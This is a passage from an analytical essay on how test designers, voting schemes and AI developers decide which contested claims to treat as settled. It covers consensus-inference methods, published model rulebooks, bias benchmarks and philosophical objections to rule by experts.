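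Learning more doesn't reliably change what people say they believe either. Kahan cites classroom research in which students who said they didn't believe in evolution learned how natural selection works but were no more likely afterwards to say they believed in evolution. People can also know about a consensus and still be unsure about the evidence behind it. The Pew Research Center found in 2006 that 62 percent of Americans thought scientists generally agreed about evolution. In a Newsweek survey the next year, only 48 percent said it was both widely accepted by scientists and well supported by evidence. The gap is weak evidence because the questions differed, but it fits Sapienza and Zingales's finding that telling people what economists think barely raised support for a carbon tax.

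Miller's example of the earth at the centre of the universe seems to support having the model change the belief anyway. Most people wouldn't call an electorate of flat-earthers informed just because it could recite the case for a round earth. But a labour economist who knows that most colleagues expect a $20 minimum wage to cost jobs, and disagrees after studying the data, would get the same score as the flat-earther. Their reasons differ in quality, but an attributed question doesn't test reasons. To treat them differently, the designer would have to judge how well the evidence supports each claim.

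It is probably most honest to publish two estimates, one for a public that knows what the experts say and one for a public that also believes them. Hardly anyone would object to relying on the second estimate if the question were the shape of the earth. On the minimum wage, the difference between the estimates would show how much of the result depends on trusting the economists.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

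A designer can sometimes work out how accurate people are without knowing any of the correct answers. Suppose two people answer many yes-or-no questions. The first is right with probability p and the second with probability q, and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't change the chance that the other makes one.

They agree on a question if both are right, with probability pq, or both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). With only two possible answers, two people who are both wrong must have given the same answer. Their agreement rate a is therefore

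a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 2pq

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2a − 1 = 1 − 2p − 2q + 4pq = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The designer can observe a, but one equation isn't enough to find both p and q. Adding a third person makes three pairs, which give three equations in three unknowns.

Suppose A and B agree on 82 percent of questions, and each of them agrees with C on 74 percent. Write x, y and z for 2p − 1 in the case of A, B and C respectively. Then

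- xy = 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64
- xz = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48
- yz = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives x² = 0.64, so x is either 0.8 or −0.8. If x is 0.8, then y is 0.8 and z is 0.6, so A and B are right 90 percent of the time and C is right 80 percent of the time. If x is −0.8, then y and z are also negative, and the accuracies are 10, 10 and 20 percent.

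Both solutions fit the data perfectly, because three people who are nearly always right agree with one another exactly as often as three people who are nearly always wrong. To choose between the solutions, the designer has to assume something about how reliable people are, such as that most are right more often than wrong.

The choice also determines the answer key. Suppose A and B say "yes" to a new question and C says "no", and the designer starts with no view about the answer. With the high accuracies, the probability that "yes" is correct is

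(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.162 / 0.170 ≈ 95 percent

With the low accuracies, the same three answers make it 95 percent likely that "no" is correct.

### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists have used this idea since the 1980s. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) wanted to help fieldworkers who ask people about their culture without knowing the correct answers or which people know the most. Their measure of competence, D, is the probability that a person knows an answer rather than having to guess. On true-or-false questions, someone who guesses is right half the time, so a person's accuracy, p, is D + (1 − D)/2. It follows that D = 2p − 1 and, by the equation above, that the product of two people's competences is 2a − 1.

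The method rests on three assumptions:

- The same answer key applies to everyone.
- People answer independently of one another.
- Each person has the same competence on every question.

Romney and colleagues also don't allow competence to be negative, which rules out the solution in which everyone is usually wrong.

In a test of the method, 41 students answered 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. Estimates of each student's knowledge, based only on agreement between students, had a correlation of 0.93 with their scores on the real answer key. The inferred key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. With only four students, two strong and two weak, it was still right on 37.

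The one mistake with the full group was on the statement that the last name of the star of the film *Spartacus* was Burton. The statement is false, but most of the students thought it was true. Romney and colleagues admit that they "can never guard against such errors completely".

The method can also show when a group has no single answer key. In Guatemala, Weller had asked people whether each of 27 diseases was contagious and whether it needed "hot" or "cold" medicines. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for the patterns that best explain who agrees with whom. If everyone shares one key, one pattern should explain much more of the variation than the others, and everyone should be positively related to it. This was true for contagion, where the first pattern explained 69 percent of the variation and the second 8 percent. For hot and cold medicines, the first two explained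 23 and 20 percent, and 11 of the 23 people were negatively related to the first. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people did not share a set of beliefs about which diseases needed which medicine.

This check is useful, but "correct" has a special meaning in this research. An anthropologist studying a community's beliefs about contagion can treat what most competent members say as correct almost by definition. All 24 people in the contagion study said that gastritis isn't contagious. Their answer is certain as a description of local belief, even though a common cause of gastritis is a bacterium that spreads from person to person. But when the question is whether minimum wages reduce employment, agreement is only evidence about the answer.

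### Mulligan's weighted votes

The philosopher Thomas Mulligan would use agreement to decide how much each vote counts. Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, rejects voting exams because nobody knows what should be on them. A person with a PhD in economics might be unable to find Iraq on a map, for example, and it isn't clear what an examiner should conclude from that. Mulligan makes the same complaint about Brennan's simulated oracle. The alternative is to estimate each voter's accuracy from past votes, with a procedure called Q that other researchers had developed:

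1. Give every voter a provisional accuracy, such as 60 percent.
2. Use these accuracies and the voting records to calculate how likely each option was to be the correct one in each past election.
3. Find the accuracies that best fit those probabilities.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Each vote then gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the voter's estimated accuracy. This is the best possible weighting if the estimates are right and the voters' errors are independent. Mulligan illustrates the benefit with a patient choosing between two treatments on the advice of five doctors. Four are interns who are right 60 percent of the time, and one is a specialist who is right 75 percent of the time. Following the majority gives the patient a 73.4 percent chance of choosing correctly, which is worse than following the specialist alone. The weighted vote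 sides with the specialist unless all four interns disagree, which raises the chance to 76.3 percent.

Mulligan also simulated 11 elections with seven voters, whose true accuracies were 25, 25, 50, 50, 75, 75 and 90 percent. An ordinary majority chose the correct option in six elections. Using only the voting records, Q estimated the accuracies as 36, 18, 45, 63, 72, 81 and 99 percent, and the resulting weights gave the correct option in all 11.

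That result is less impressive than it looks. The last voter has so much weight that the others can win only if nearly all of them vote the other way. This voter happened to be right in all 11 elections, which someone with 90 percent accuracy would manage only about 31 percent of the time.

The provisional accuracies can reverse the outcome, although Mulligan says they have almost no effect on it. Mulligan's claim holds for the two sets of starting values in the example, but if everyone starts at 40 percent instead of 60, every step produces the mirror image of the original calculation. Q then settles on 64, 82, 55, 37, 28, 19 and 1 percent, and the weighted vote picks the wrong option in all 11 elections. Mulligan rules this out by assuming that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong. If even that were false, Mulligan says, there would be no hope of good decisions in politics.

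A larger difficulty is that voters may not be trying to answer the same question. The doctors all want the patient to live, but two people who agree about every economic effect of Brexit might still vote differently because one cares more about national sovereignty. Mulligan accepts that the method needs a shared goal, and suggests that it could be very general, such as justice. But people who agree only that they want justice can disagree about what it requires, and the voting records don't show whether a vote reflects a factual mistake or a different idea of justice.

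Mulligan doesn't claim that the system would work better than ordinary democracy in practice, and says only trying it could settle the question. The system would require a government database of how everyone had voted.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The methods so far tend to favour the majority's answer, or a weighted version of it. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, can favour a minority's answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Reciprocal scoring instead rewards people for predicting another team's forecast. Prelec originally designed the serum to encourage honest answers to questions that nobody can check. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* describes later uses in medical diagnosis and political forecasting, and a 2017 follow-up on finding the right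 answer when most of the crowd is wrong.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known. Sixty percent say yes, and they expect 90 percent of everyone to say yes. The other 40 percent know the capital is Harrisburg but realise that many people don't, so they expect 70 percent to say yes.

The main part of the score is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares. A separate part rewards accurate predictions. The average prediction is about 81 percent for "yes" and 16 percent for "no", so "yes" scores log(0.60 / 0.81), or about −0.3, and "no" scores log(0.40 / 0.16), or about 0.9. The minority's answer scores higher because the people who know the truth also know that many others get it wrong.

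### Shared errors and rival camps

Agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if people's mistakes are independent. If B in the earlier example starts copying A, the two agree 100 percent of the time, and each still agrees with C 74 percent of the time. The same equations now give accuracies of 100 percent for A and B and 74 percent for C. A and B look perfect because they share their mistakes, and C looks worse, although nobody's actual accuracy has changed.

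Economists who learned the same mistaken model of minimum wages would also tend to make the same errors, and an economist who doubted the model would look less competent. Attributed wording can't correct this mistake either, since it accurately reports what the experts believe. The Bayesian truth serum can correct a popular error only if a minority knows the truth, as in the Philadelphia example.

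Rival camps cause more trouble. Suppose 60 voters belong to camp one and 40 to camp two, and they vote in a series of elections between an option that suits camp one and an option that suits camp two. Each voter independently picks their own camp's option 90 percent of the time. Two voters in the same camp then agree 82 percent of the time, just as A and B originally did. Two in different camps agree 18 percent of the time, and 2 × 0.18 − 1 is −0.64, or 0.8 × −0.8. The equations therefore fit perfectly if each voter in one camp is right 90 percent of the time and each voter in the other is right 10 percent of the time.

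The votes alone don't show which camp is usually right. Mulligan's assumption about unanimous votes implies that it is the larger camp, even if the camps have 51 and 49 members. Each voter in the smaller camp would then have a negative weight, log(0.1 / 0.9) or about −2.2, so their votes for their own candidate would count for the opponent. The procedure would treat the smaller camp as reliably mistaken even if the two camps only had different interests.

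Cultural consensus theory does better here, because Romney and colleagues would take the negative relationship between the camps as a sign that there is no single answer key. But a test designer can hide the camps by accident. Suppose the same 100 people take a test in which four-fifths of the questions are basic facts that everyone gets right, and the camps disagree on the rest as before. Any two people now agree on at least 83 percent of the questions. Everyone is positively related to the first pattern, which is more than six times as strong as the second. That ratio was about five in the students' general-knowledge test, so this test would pass, and the method would mark the larger camp's answers to the contested questions as correct.

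Attributed wording, such as "according to economists," at least makes the problem visible, because a question worded that way has no clear answer when economists are split. The designer can instead ask whether economists disagree, for example about the effects of a $15 minimum wage. People on both sides of the dispute could answer that correctly.

The Bayesian truth serum needs people to start from similar assumptions about what others think, which rival camps may not share. If each camp has half the population and everyone knows it, both answers score zero. If people misjudge the split, the scores reflect the error. Suppose 20 percent of the public believes a conspiracy theory and everyone, including the believers, expects the figure to be 5 percent. The theory scores log(0.20 / 0.05), or about 1.4, which is higher than the score for the correct answer about Pennsylvania's capital.

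## How AI developers decide which disputed claims a model treats as settled

Chatbot developers can't leave out disputed questions the way test designers can, because users choose what to ask. When someone asks ChatGPT or Claude whether minimum wages cost jobs, the model can pick a side, describe the dispute or decline to answer. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public rulebook for how ChatGPT and its other models should behave, discourages declining and calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "a form of agenda". Developers therefore need some rule for when to treat a factual dispute as settled.

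A model that grades people's answers needs a stricter rule for disputed claims than a chatbot does, because it has to either award the mark or withhold it. If a teacher asks it to mark a student's claim that a $15 minimum wage wouldn't reduce employment, it can't just discuss the evidence at length, as a chatbot could.

The same problem arises if a researcher asks a model to answer a survey as a better-informed version of a particular voter. This would be an easy substitute for the regression in the simulated oracle, but it would have no written answer key. The model would rely on whatever it had learned about minimum wages in training, as Bartels's study relied on the interviewers' own judgement.

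### The written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the rules they want their models to follow. The table compares *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers Anthropic's Claude models, with the October 2025 text of OpenAI's Model Spec.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence clearly favours one answer | Be accurate, even on politically sensitive topics | Emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support, without false neutrality |
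| Informed people disagree | Try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus | Describe the significant views, giving each attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence |
| The evidence conflicts with an official position | Match confidence to the evidence, even against scientific or government bodies | Use evidence from reliable sources |
| A customer wants a one-sided answer | Businesses can turn off balance, for example for debate practice | Users and developers can override objectivity with explicit instructions |

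OpenAI has since revised its document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the December 2025 update mainly added principles for teenage users, and the August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Neither announcement mentions a change to the rules for disputed topics.

Anthropic and OpenAI would probably agree about most easy cases. Both would want a model to tell a user that the earth is round and to avoid ruling on whether euthanasia should be legal. They differ more in how they treat authority. Anthropic wants Claude to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", which leaves the model to judge whether its reason is good. OpenAI puts more weight on reliable sources and on how widely people accept a view.

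"Acceptance" is ambiguous because OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. In Sapienza and Zingales's survey, economists were about four times as likely as the public to consider the carbon tax a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy standards. A model that allocated space by expert opinion would therefore give that view far more of its answer than one that used public opinion. The emphasis on reliable sources suggests that OpenAI means experts, at least on factual questions. But acceptance and evidence can also conflict, as they did when most American geologists dismissed continental drift. OpenAI doesn't specify which should take priority in such cases.

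Anthropic's rule on calibration avoids part of this difficulty. When a calibrated speaker is 80 percent confident, they are right about 80 percent of the time. Claude can therefore report how likely a claim is without declaring it settled, which is close to what Jeffrey wanted from scientists. The rule is sensible, but someone still has to check the calibration against claims with known answers. Good calibration on questions about capital cities wouldn't show that the model's 80 percent confidence in a claim about the minimum wage is reliable.

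Both companies also have to separate factual questions from moral ones, and many political questions are both. In OpenAI's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the model mentions extra revenue and fairness on one side, and lower investment and capital flight on the other. It then describes the choice as a balance between revenue, economic impact and values. This is fair but incomplete, because how much investment falls when taxes rise is a question for social science, and economists have evidence about it. The sample gives no indication of how large the effect is or how sure anyone is about it. A user could conclude that the size of the effect is a matter of political taste.

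Anthropic also permits something close to attributed wording. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without taking a position on whether tarot works, provided the context makes this clear. By the same reasoning, it could explain what a competitive labour market model predicts about minimum wages. But the user can then ask whether the prediction is true, and answering that requires taking a position.

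### From the rules to the model

These documents influence what a model learns. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company uses the text at several stages of training and that Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, adds that the company uses it to rank responses during training. Suppose Claude drafts two answers about rent control, one stating as fact that it reduces housing supply and the other describing a dispute. If the ranking favours the second, Claude becomes more likely to treat similar claims as open, even if nobody has written that rent control is contested.

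The published rules are also incomplete. Anthropic gives its models more specific guidelines, some of which it uses mainly in training and doesn't publish widely. One example it gives is guidance on how to weigh search results that differ in reliability. A guideline that ranked economics journals above think tanks, or government agencies above both, could determine what a model tells people about the minimum wage. Anthropic says such guidelines must never conflict with the constitution, but the constitution doesn't rank sources, so many rankings would be consistent with it.

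OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes to the company's rules for its models, and that dozens have contributed text. The company also collects public feedback, but staff from across the company approve the final version. This process is more open than the one behind most answer keys.

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of what its models do, and has released a set of tests to track the difference. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside study, tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how models should behave, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent across developers. Those statements cover all kinds of behaviour, so the figure doesn't show how often models break the rules on disputed facts.

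Customers who build apps on a model can also change the rules. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the app's user may not know this. Two people could therefore ask the same model the same question through different apps and get different answers. OpenAI holds its own products to a stricter standard of objectivity, and has promised never to intentionally compromise it in ChatGPT through hidden instructions.

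AI risk is an awkward subject for these companies because they are parties to the dispute. Anthropic tells Claude not to favour the company's interests when deciding how to help people, but also to weigh reputational and financial harm to Anthropic. OpenAI wants its models to criticise OpenAI when a user asks. Neither rule covers whether a model should report the AI experts' estimate of extinction risk or the superforecasters' much lower one. Reporting both, with dates, seems the obvious answer, though it probably won't satisfy a user who wants a single number.

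### The American government's rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

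The order's first condition is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI already ask of their models. Like their guidance, it doesn't define reliable information. The order names no scientific body, expert panel or consensus threshold for deciding what is true.

In practice, the developer decides first, and the agency buying the model then judges whether the developer has complied. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, issued guidance called *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It told agencies to write the two conditions into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as acceptable-use policies and summaries of how a model works. Under the order, a vendor may have to pay the cost of removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor failed to fix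 a violation.

Asking for documents is fairly light-handed, and much better than having officials write a list of correct answers. But the order isn't neutral about every disputed claim. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideological dogma, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it says DEI introduces into models. Both terms are politically charged, but both involve claims that researchers can test, such as whether employers respond differently to identical job applications from people of different races. To avoid a dispute with a customer, a cautious vendor might have its model treat a well-supported finding on this subject as mere opinion, which would conflict with the order's first condition.

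### Where tests get their correct answers

Developers also need reference answers to measure whether a model is accurate. SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions. Its designers wanted each question to have a single indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time. One person wrote a question and its answer, a second answered it without seeing that answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two matched. A third person then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions and matched the reference answer on 94.4 percent. After examining the mismatches, the researchers estimated that about 3 percent of the benchmark's questions were flawed.

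The rule about indisputable answers should keep most contested claims out. If one slipped past it, the check by a second person wouldn't reliably catch it. Suppose 70 percent of the people writing and checking questions would say that minimum wages reduce employment, and 30 percent would say they don't. Two people chosen at random would agree with probability

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

The question would pass the check 58 percent of the time. In about one in six of those cases (0.09 / 0.58), the reference answer would be the one most of the group rejects. If both people looked up the answer on the same website, the question would pass even more often.

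If a benchmark included a disputed economics question and used one side's position as the correct answer, a model that gave that position would be right. SimpleQA sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so the reply "economists disagree" would most likely count as not attempted. A developer who trained models to raise their share of correct answers on such questions would therefore teach them to take sides.

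Tests of political bias mostly do without reference answers. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, running from a version with strong liberal wording through a neutral one to a version with strong conservative wording. Another language model scores each response from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

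- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- escalating the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of political bias. The second figure depends heavily on how rarely people ask about politics, so it is a poor measure of how the model handles disputed claims.

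*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that OpenAI never defines "bias", and that its test is mostly about behaviour such as expressing opinions or echoing a user's emotional language. The criticism is partly justified, because the test covers contested claims mainly under the category of one-sided coverage. But if a model responds that most studies find small employment effects from moderate minimum wages, the grading model has to classify this as either slanted or an accurate summary, and it uses its own information about what most studies find as the answer key.

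*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's test, which uses 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Each pair makes the same request from opposing political perspectives, and a Claude model judges whether the two responses are equally helpful and well argued. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced these.

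Equal treatment is a good standard only when both sides have a reasonable case. If one prompt asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and another asks for evidence that they don't, an honest model should respond to the two quite differently. A test of equal treatment therefore works only if someone has already removed the settled questions from the list of topics, and this selection takes the place of marking the correct answers.

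### What models do in practice

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked roughly 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all of the models' answers as leaning left. Democrats tended to see this too, though less strongly than Republicans. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant.

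This is useful evidence about how people perceive the answers, but it can't show whether the answers follow expert opinion. An accurate statement will look slanted if one party's supporters reject it. If economists are right about the carbon tax, for example, a model that agrees with them will look biased to most of the public. An instruction to be neutral could reduce perceived slant either by removing opinions or by weakening factual claims, and only the first would be an improvement.

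The wording of a question also affects a model's answer. In OpenAI's test of its models, they stayed close to objective on neutral or mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly worded liberal prompts had the largest effect. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask a model each question only once, since Nordhaus and Rivers found that even changing a statement from positive to negative altered economists' answers.

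There is also some evidence that a model's answer depends on the language of the question. In 2025, the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, asked five chatbots in English and in Chinese about subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. When asked in English where COVID-19 came from, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok described transmission from animals at a market in Wuhan as the most widely accepted theory and also mentioned a possible laboratory leak. In Chinese, all five chatbots called the origin an unsolved mystery or a natural spillover. The investigation was small and the models have changed since, but the likely cause remains. Models learn from different texts in different languages, and censorship affects which Chinese texts are available.

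When a model gives conflicting answers to the same question in two languages, even someone who doesn't know the right answer can tell that something is wrong. The virus has only one origin, so if a model calls the market theory the leading one in English and the question a mystery in Chinese, at least one answer misrepresents the evidence. Developers could check a model's consistency on any contested claim without deciding whether the claim is true, for instance by giving the model the Chicago panel's statements in positive and negative forms and in several languages. A model could pass this check and still be wrong, because it could repeat the same mistake in every language.

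### Deferring to experts or describing the dispute

The best reason for a model to defer to expert consensus is that its developer usually has no better source. AI companies employ few labour economists or epidemiologists, and a model that relies on its own reading of the evidence over the experts' could be confidently wrong in millions of conversations. Users can also check what experts believe more easily than they can check the evidence itself. Consensus gives the company some protection from its own political leanings, because it can point to a standard it didn't invent.

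Deferring to expert consensus works well for evolution but badly for many questions people argue about. Most claims have never been put to a good poll of experts. Where polls exist, the result can depend on the wording and on how much agreement counts as consensus. Experts also change their minds, and a model that learned mostly from older texts could keep repeating a consensus that has since collapsed, as the one on minimum wages did.

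Describing the dispute lets people see the reasons on each side and apply their own values. Anthropic also argues that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Someone who asks the same chatbot about everything may not hear a different view, whereas students whose economics professor is wrong about tariffs can hear one in another class.

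Presenting a claim as disputed can mislead readers as much as presenting it as settled. A summary that gives each side one paragraph makes a 93-to-7 split among scientists look even, and most readers don't know the field well enough to correct for this. Vague answers are also safer for a company that wants customers in both political parties. Anthropic calls deliberately noncommittal answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice", and it is right to treat them as a form of dishonesty. But readers can't easily tell such an answer from one that is vague because the claim is uncertain.

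A chatbot has an advantage over a true-or-false test because it can ask which version of the question the user means. For the minimum wage, it could ask how large the increase is and where it would apply, report what economists said when polled about a similar increase and when the poll was taken, and then give its own estimate with a probability. Users could rely on the poll or, if they don't trust economists, look at the studies.

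A model that is grading can't do this, since the student has already answered. For a contested claim, it would be fairer to grade how well the student uses the evidence, whichever side they take. That takes more judgement than checking an answer against a list, and a developer would have to test whether the model gives the same mark to equally good essays on opposite sides.

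## Whether choosing the experts already settles the political dispute

Test designers and chatbot developers both tend to rely on experts for contested answers, so somebody has to choose the experts. Critics can charge that this choice already settles the value-laden questions that the designers promised to leave to the public. As an argument, the charge runs roughly like this:

1. The result of a voting test or an informed-opinion estimate depends on its answer key.
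2. On contested claims, the answer key depends on which experts the designer consults, what the designer asks them and how much agreement the designer requires.
3. People with different political values would make those choices differently, and no neutral rule can pick between them.
4. So whoever makes the choices partly decides the political question by their own values.
5. The designers promised to leave questions of value to the public.
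6. So the designers have broken their promise.

Premise 1 matters more in some cases than in others. In the invented minimum-wage example, switching the official answer changed the estimate far less when one question in ten was contested than when half were, so "settles" is too strong a word for the one-in-ten case. Premise 2 is hard to deny, given how much economists' answers vary with the wording and the panel. Most of the dispute is about premise 3, which can mean three different things.

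### Three ways for values to get in

Sometimes answering a question requires a value judgement. Buturovic and Klein asked whether overseas workers are "exploited", which depends on an idea of fair treatment. Reiss finds less obvious value judgements in measures such as GDP. Replacing the experts doesn't help, because economists of any school would still be giving a moral opinion, but rewording the question often helps. Holst and Molander, in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, point out that how things are and how they ought to be are logically separate questions, even though policymaking involves both. A designer could ask experts what a factory pays and let the public decide whether that is exploitation.

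The criteria for expertise may also favour one side. Requiring a PhD in economics brings in mostly mainstream economists. Holst and Molander also count practical experience as a source of expertise, so a union official or a restaurant owner might claim a place on a panel about minimum wages. They quote the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who defines experts as people with more true beliefs, or fewer false ones, about a subject than the vast majority of people. He also requires experts to know a substantial amount and be able to apply it to new questions. A designer can't apply this sensible definition directly to a contested claim, because knowing whose beliefs are true would require already having the correct answer that the experts are meant to supply.

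Goldman therefore lists indirect signs: how well a person argues against rivals, whether other experts agree, the person's past record, and evidence of interests or bias. These help, but Holst and Molander acknowledge that laypeople often can't judge the arguments.

A criterion for choosing experts can seem fair or unfair depending on the answers it produces. In Cato Unbound's *Truth Isn’t Self-Evident; Mistake Isn’t Deliberate* (2006), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman noted that American economists then agreed with him about free trade and a few other basic issues. But he thought economics had been "a disaster area" from a free-market perspective from the 1930s through the 1970s. A supporter of free markets in 1950 would have had little reason to accept "ask the economists" as a neutral rule. A designer can check how much the choice of experts affects the answer by polling several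 plausible groups. If they all give the same answer, choosing one group over another didn't decide the dispute.

The standard of proof people apply can reflect which mistakes they think are worse, as with the invented economists Ana and Ben. This can affect whether they accept a claim that is probable but unproven, but it makes almost no difference when a claim is practically certain.

| How values get in | A question this affects | A question it leaves alone |
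|---|---|---|
| The question is evaluative | Is free trade good for America? | Did the 2025 tariffs raise federal revenue? |
| The criteria for expertise favour one side | Does the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 exceed 1 percent? | Does a virus cause COVID-19? |
| The standard of proof reflects a view about errors | Would a $20 minimum wage noticeably reduce employment? | Did humans develop from earlier animal species? |

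Premise 3 is therefore true of many contested claims, but for different reasons, so fixing one problem may not fix another. Adding heterodox economists to a panel won't make "exploited" a factual term, and careful wording won't settle whether a designer should trust AI researchers or superforecasters.

### Estlund's requirement

The philosopher David Estlund raises an objection that would apply even if the experts were right. He breaks the case for epistocracy into three claims: some political decisions really are better than others, some people know better than others which decisions are better, and this knowledge entitles them to rule. He accepts the first two, at least for the sake of argument, but rejects the third.

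In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), written during a debate with Caplan, Estlund sums up his objection as "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If knowing best were enough, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else as long as they were correct about what the laws should be. Estlund says the argument doesn't improve if economists replace Catholics.

Knowledge doesn't confer political authority by itself. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund proposes that authority must be justifiable to the people under it in terms that no "qualified" point of view would reject. A point of view can be qualified and still be mistaken. People who deny that the pope has special political wisdom might be wrong about the pope, but they aren't crazy or vicious, so their objection counts. People who object to an arrangement because it doesn't make them king, or because it gives too much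 power to the fairies, can be ignored. Estlund largely leaves open where the boundary lies between these extremes.

Estlund calls appeals to some citizens' superior wisdom as a reason to give them more power "invidious comparisons", and he suspects that all of them can be reasonably denied. He thinks the hardest case is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund grants that nobody could reasonably deny that a well-educated population tends to rule more wisely. But according to what is known as the demographic objection, one could reasonably deny that giving educated people more votes would help, because they may share biases that cancel out the benefit of their education.

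Ingham and Wiens show in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* that the problem is more general. They compare knowledge to statins, which reduce a patient's risk of heart disease. People who take statins can still have a higher average risk than people who don't, because high-risk patients are the ones who take them. Similarly, knowledge could make each person more likely to vote well, yet knowledgeable people could vote worse on average if whatever led them to acquire the knowledge also biased them.

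The same could happen with experts. Suppose studying economics raises anyone's chance of answering a certain question correctly by 10 percentage points. If the people drawn to economics start at 50 percent because they share a misleading assumption, they end up at 60 percent, which is still worse than the public if everyone else is at 65 percent. Ingham and Wiens conclude that there is no reason to expect the voters an epistocracy selects to do better than the general public, though they don't claim that universal suffrage is better either. This scepticism seems less justified for experts, because some of what they say can be checked against later events, while there is rarely an agreed way to tell who voted "correctly".

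### Applying the requirement to the choice of experts

Estlund's point about education also applies to answer keys. Nearly everyone could accept that the public would choose better policies if it knew the truth about minimum wages, but it doesn't follow that everyone must accept that the public would choose better if it shared the Chicago panel's beliefs.

In the 2006 debate, Estlund said much the same about Caplan's economists. He recognised that Caplan had controlled for characteristics such as race and gender, but thought one could reasonably worry that some unknown factor accompanies higher education and distorts people's judgement. He didn't claim to have this worry himself, since his argument requires only that a reasonable citizen could. He also favoured some state education for citizens but wanted its content chosen carefully, writing in Cato Unbound's *How Bad Are Voters* (2006)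 that a view's being true "would not be enough to get it on the curriculum". Choosing the correct answers for a test that decides who may vote would presumably require at least as much care.

The requirement applies only where someone exercises political power. An economist who publishes a survey with a badly chosen answer key has made a mistake but hasn't exercised political power over anyone. A newspaper that prints an estimate of informed opinion hasn't either. A voting exam gives its examiners power over people, and so does a simulated oracle whose results the government must follow. A designer therefore has to meet a higher standard for these uses than for research, even if the questions are identical.

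Caplan replied to Estlund in Cato Unbound (2006) that many of the public's economic views aren't reasonable, and he called the average American's views "at least moderately crazy and vicious". If holding such views disqualifies people from objecting, Estlund's requirement no longer protects them. But the argument is circular when the question is which experts to trust. Caplan judges the public's views by the economists' standard, and if disagreeing with economists disqualifies a person, no qualified person can object to using economists as the standard. Still, Caplan is right to ask how wrong a majority can be before Estlund would call it unreasonable, and Estlund's requirement doesn't provide an answer.

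Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, also doubts that anyone has found a principled line between qualified and unqualified views, and offers an argument that doesn't need one. On this account, an expert can have authority over me because following the expert helps me do what I ought to do more reliably than using my own judgement would. That works only if I can identify the expert reliably enough. If finding the right expert is as hard as answering the original question, following one doesn't help me. In a society with many different outlooks, Viehoff thinks, people usually either have no good reason to follow experts or have reason to follow different ones, so no expert has authority over everybody.

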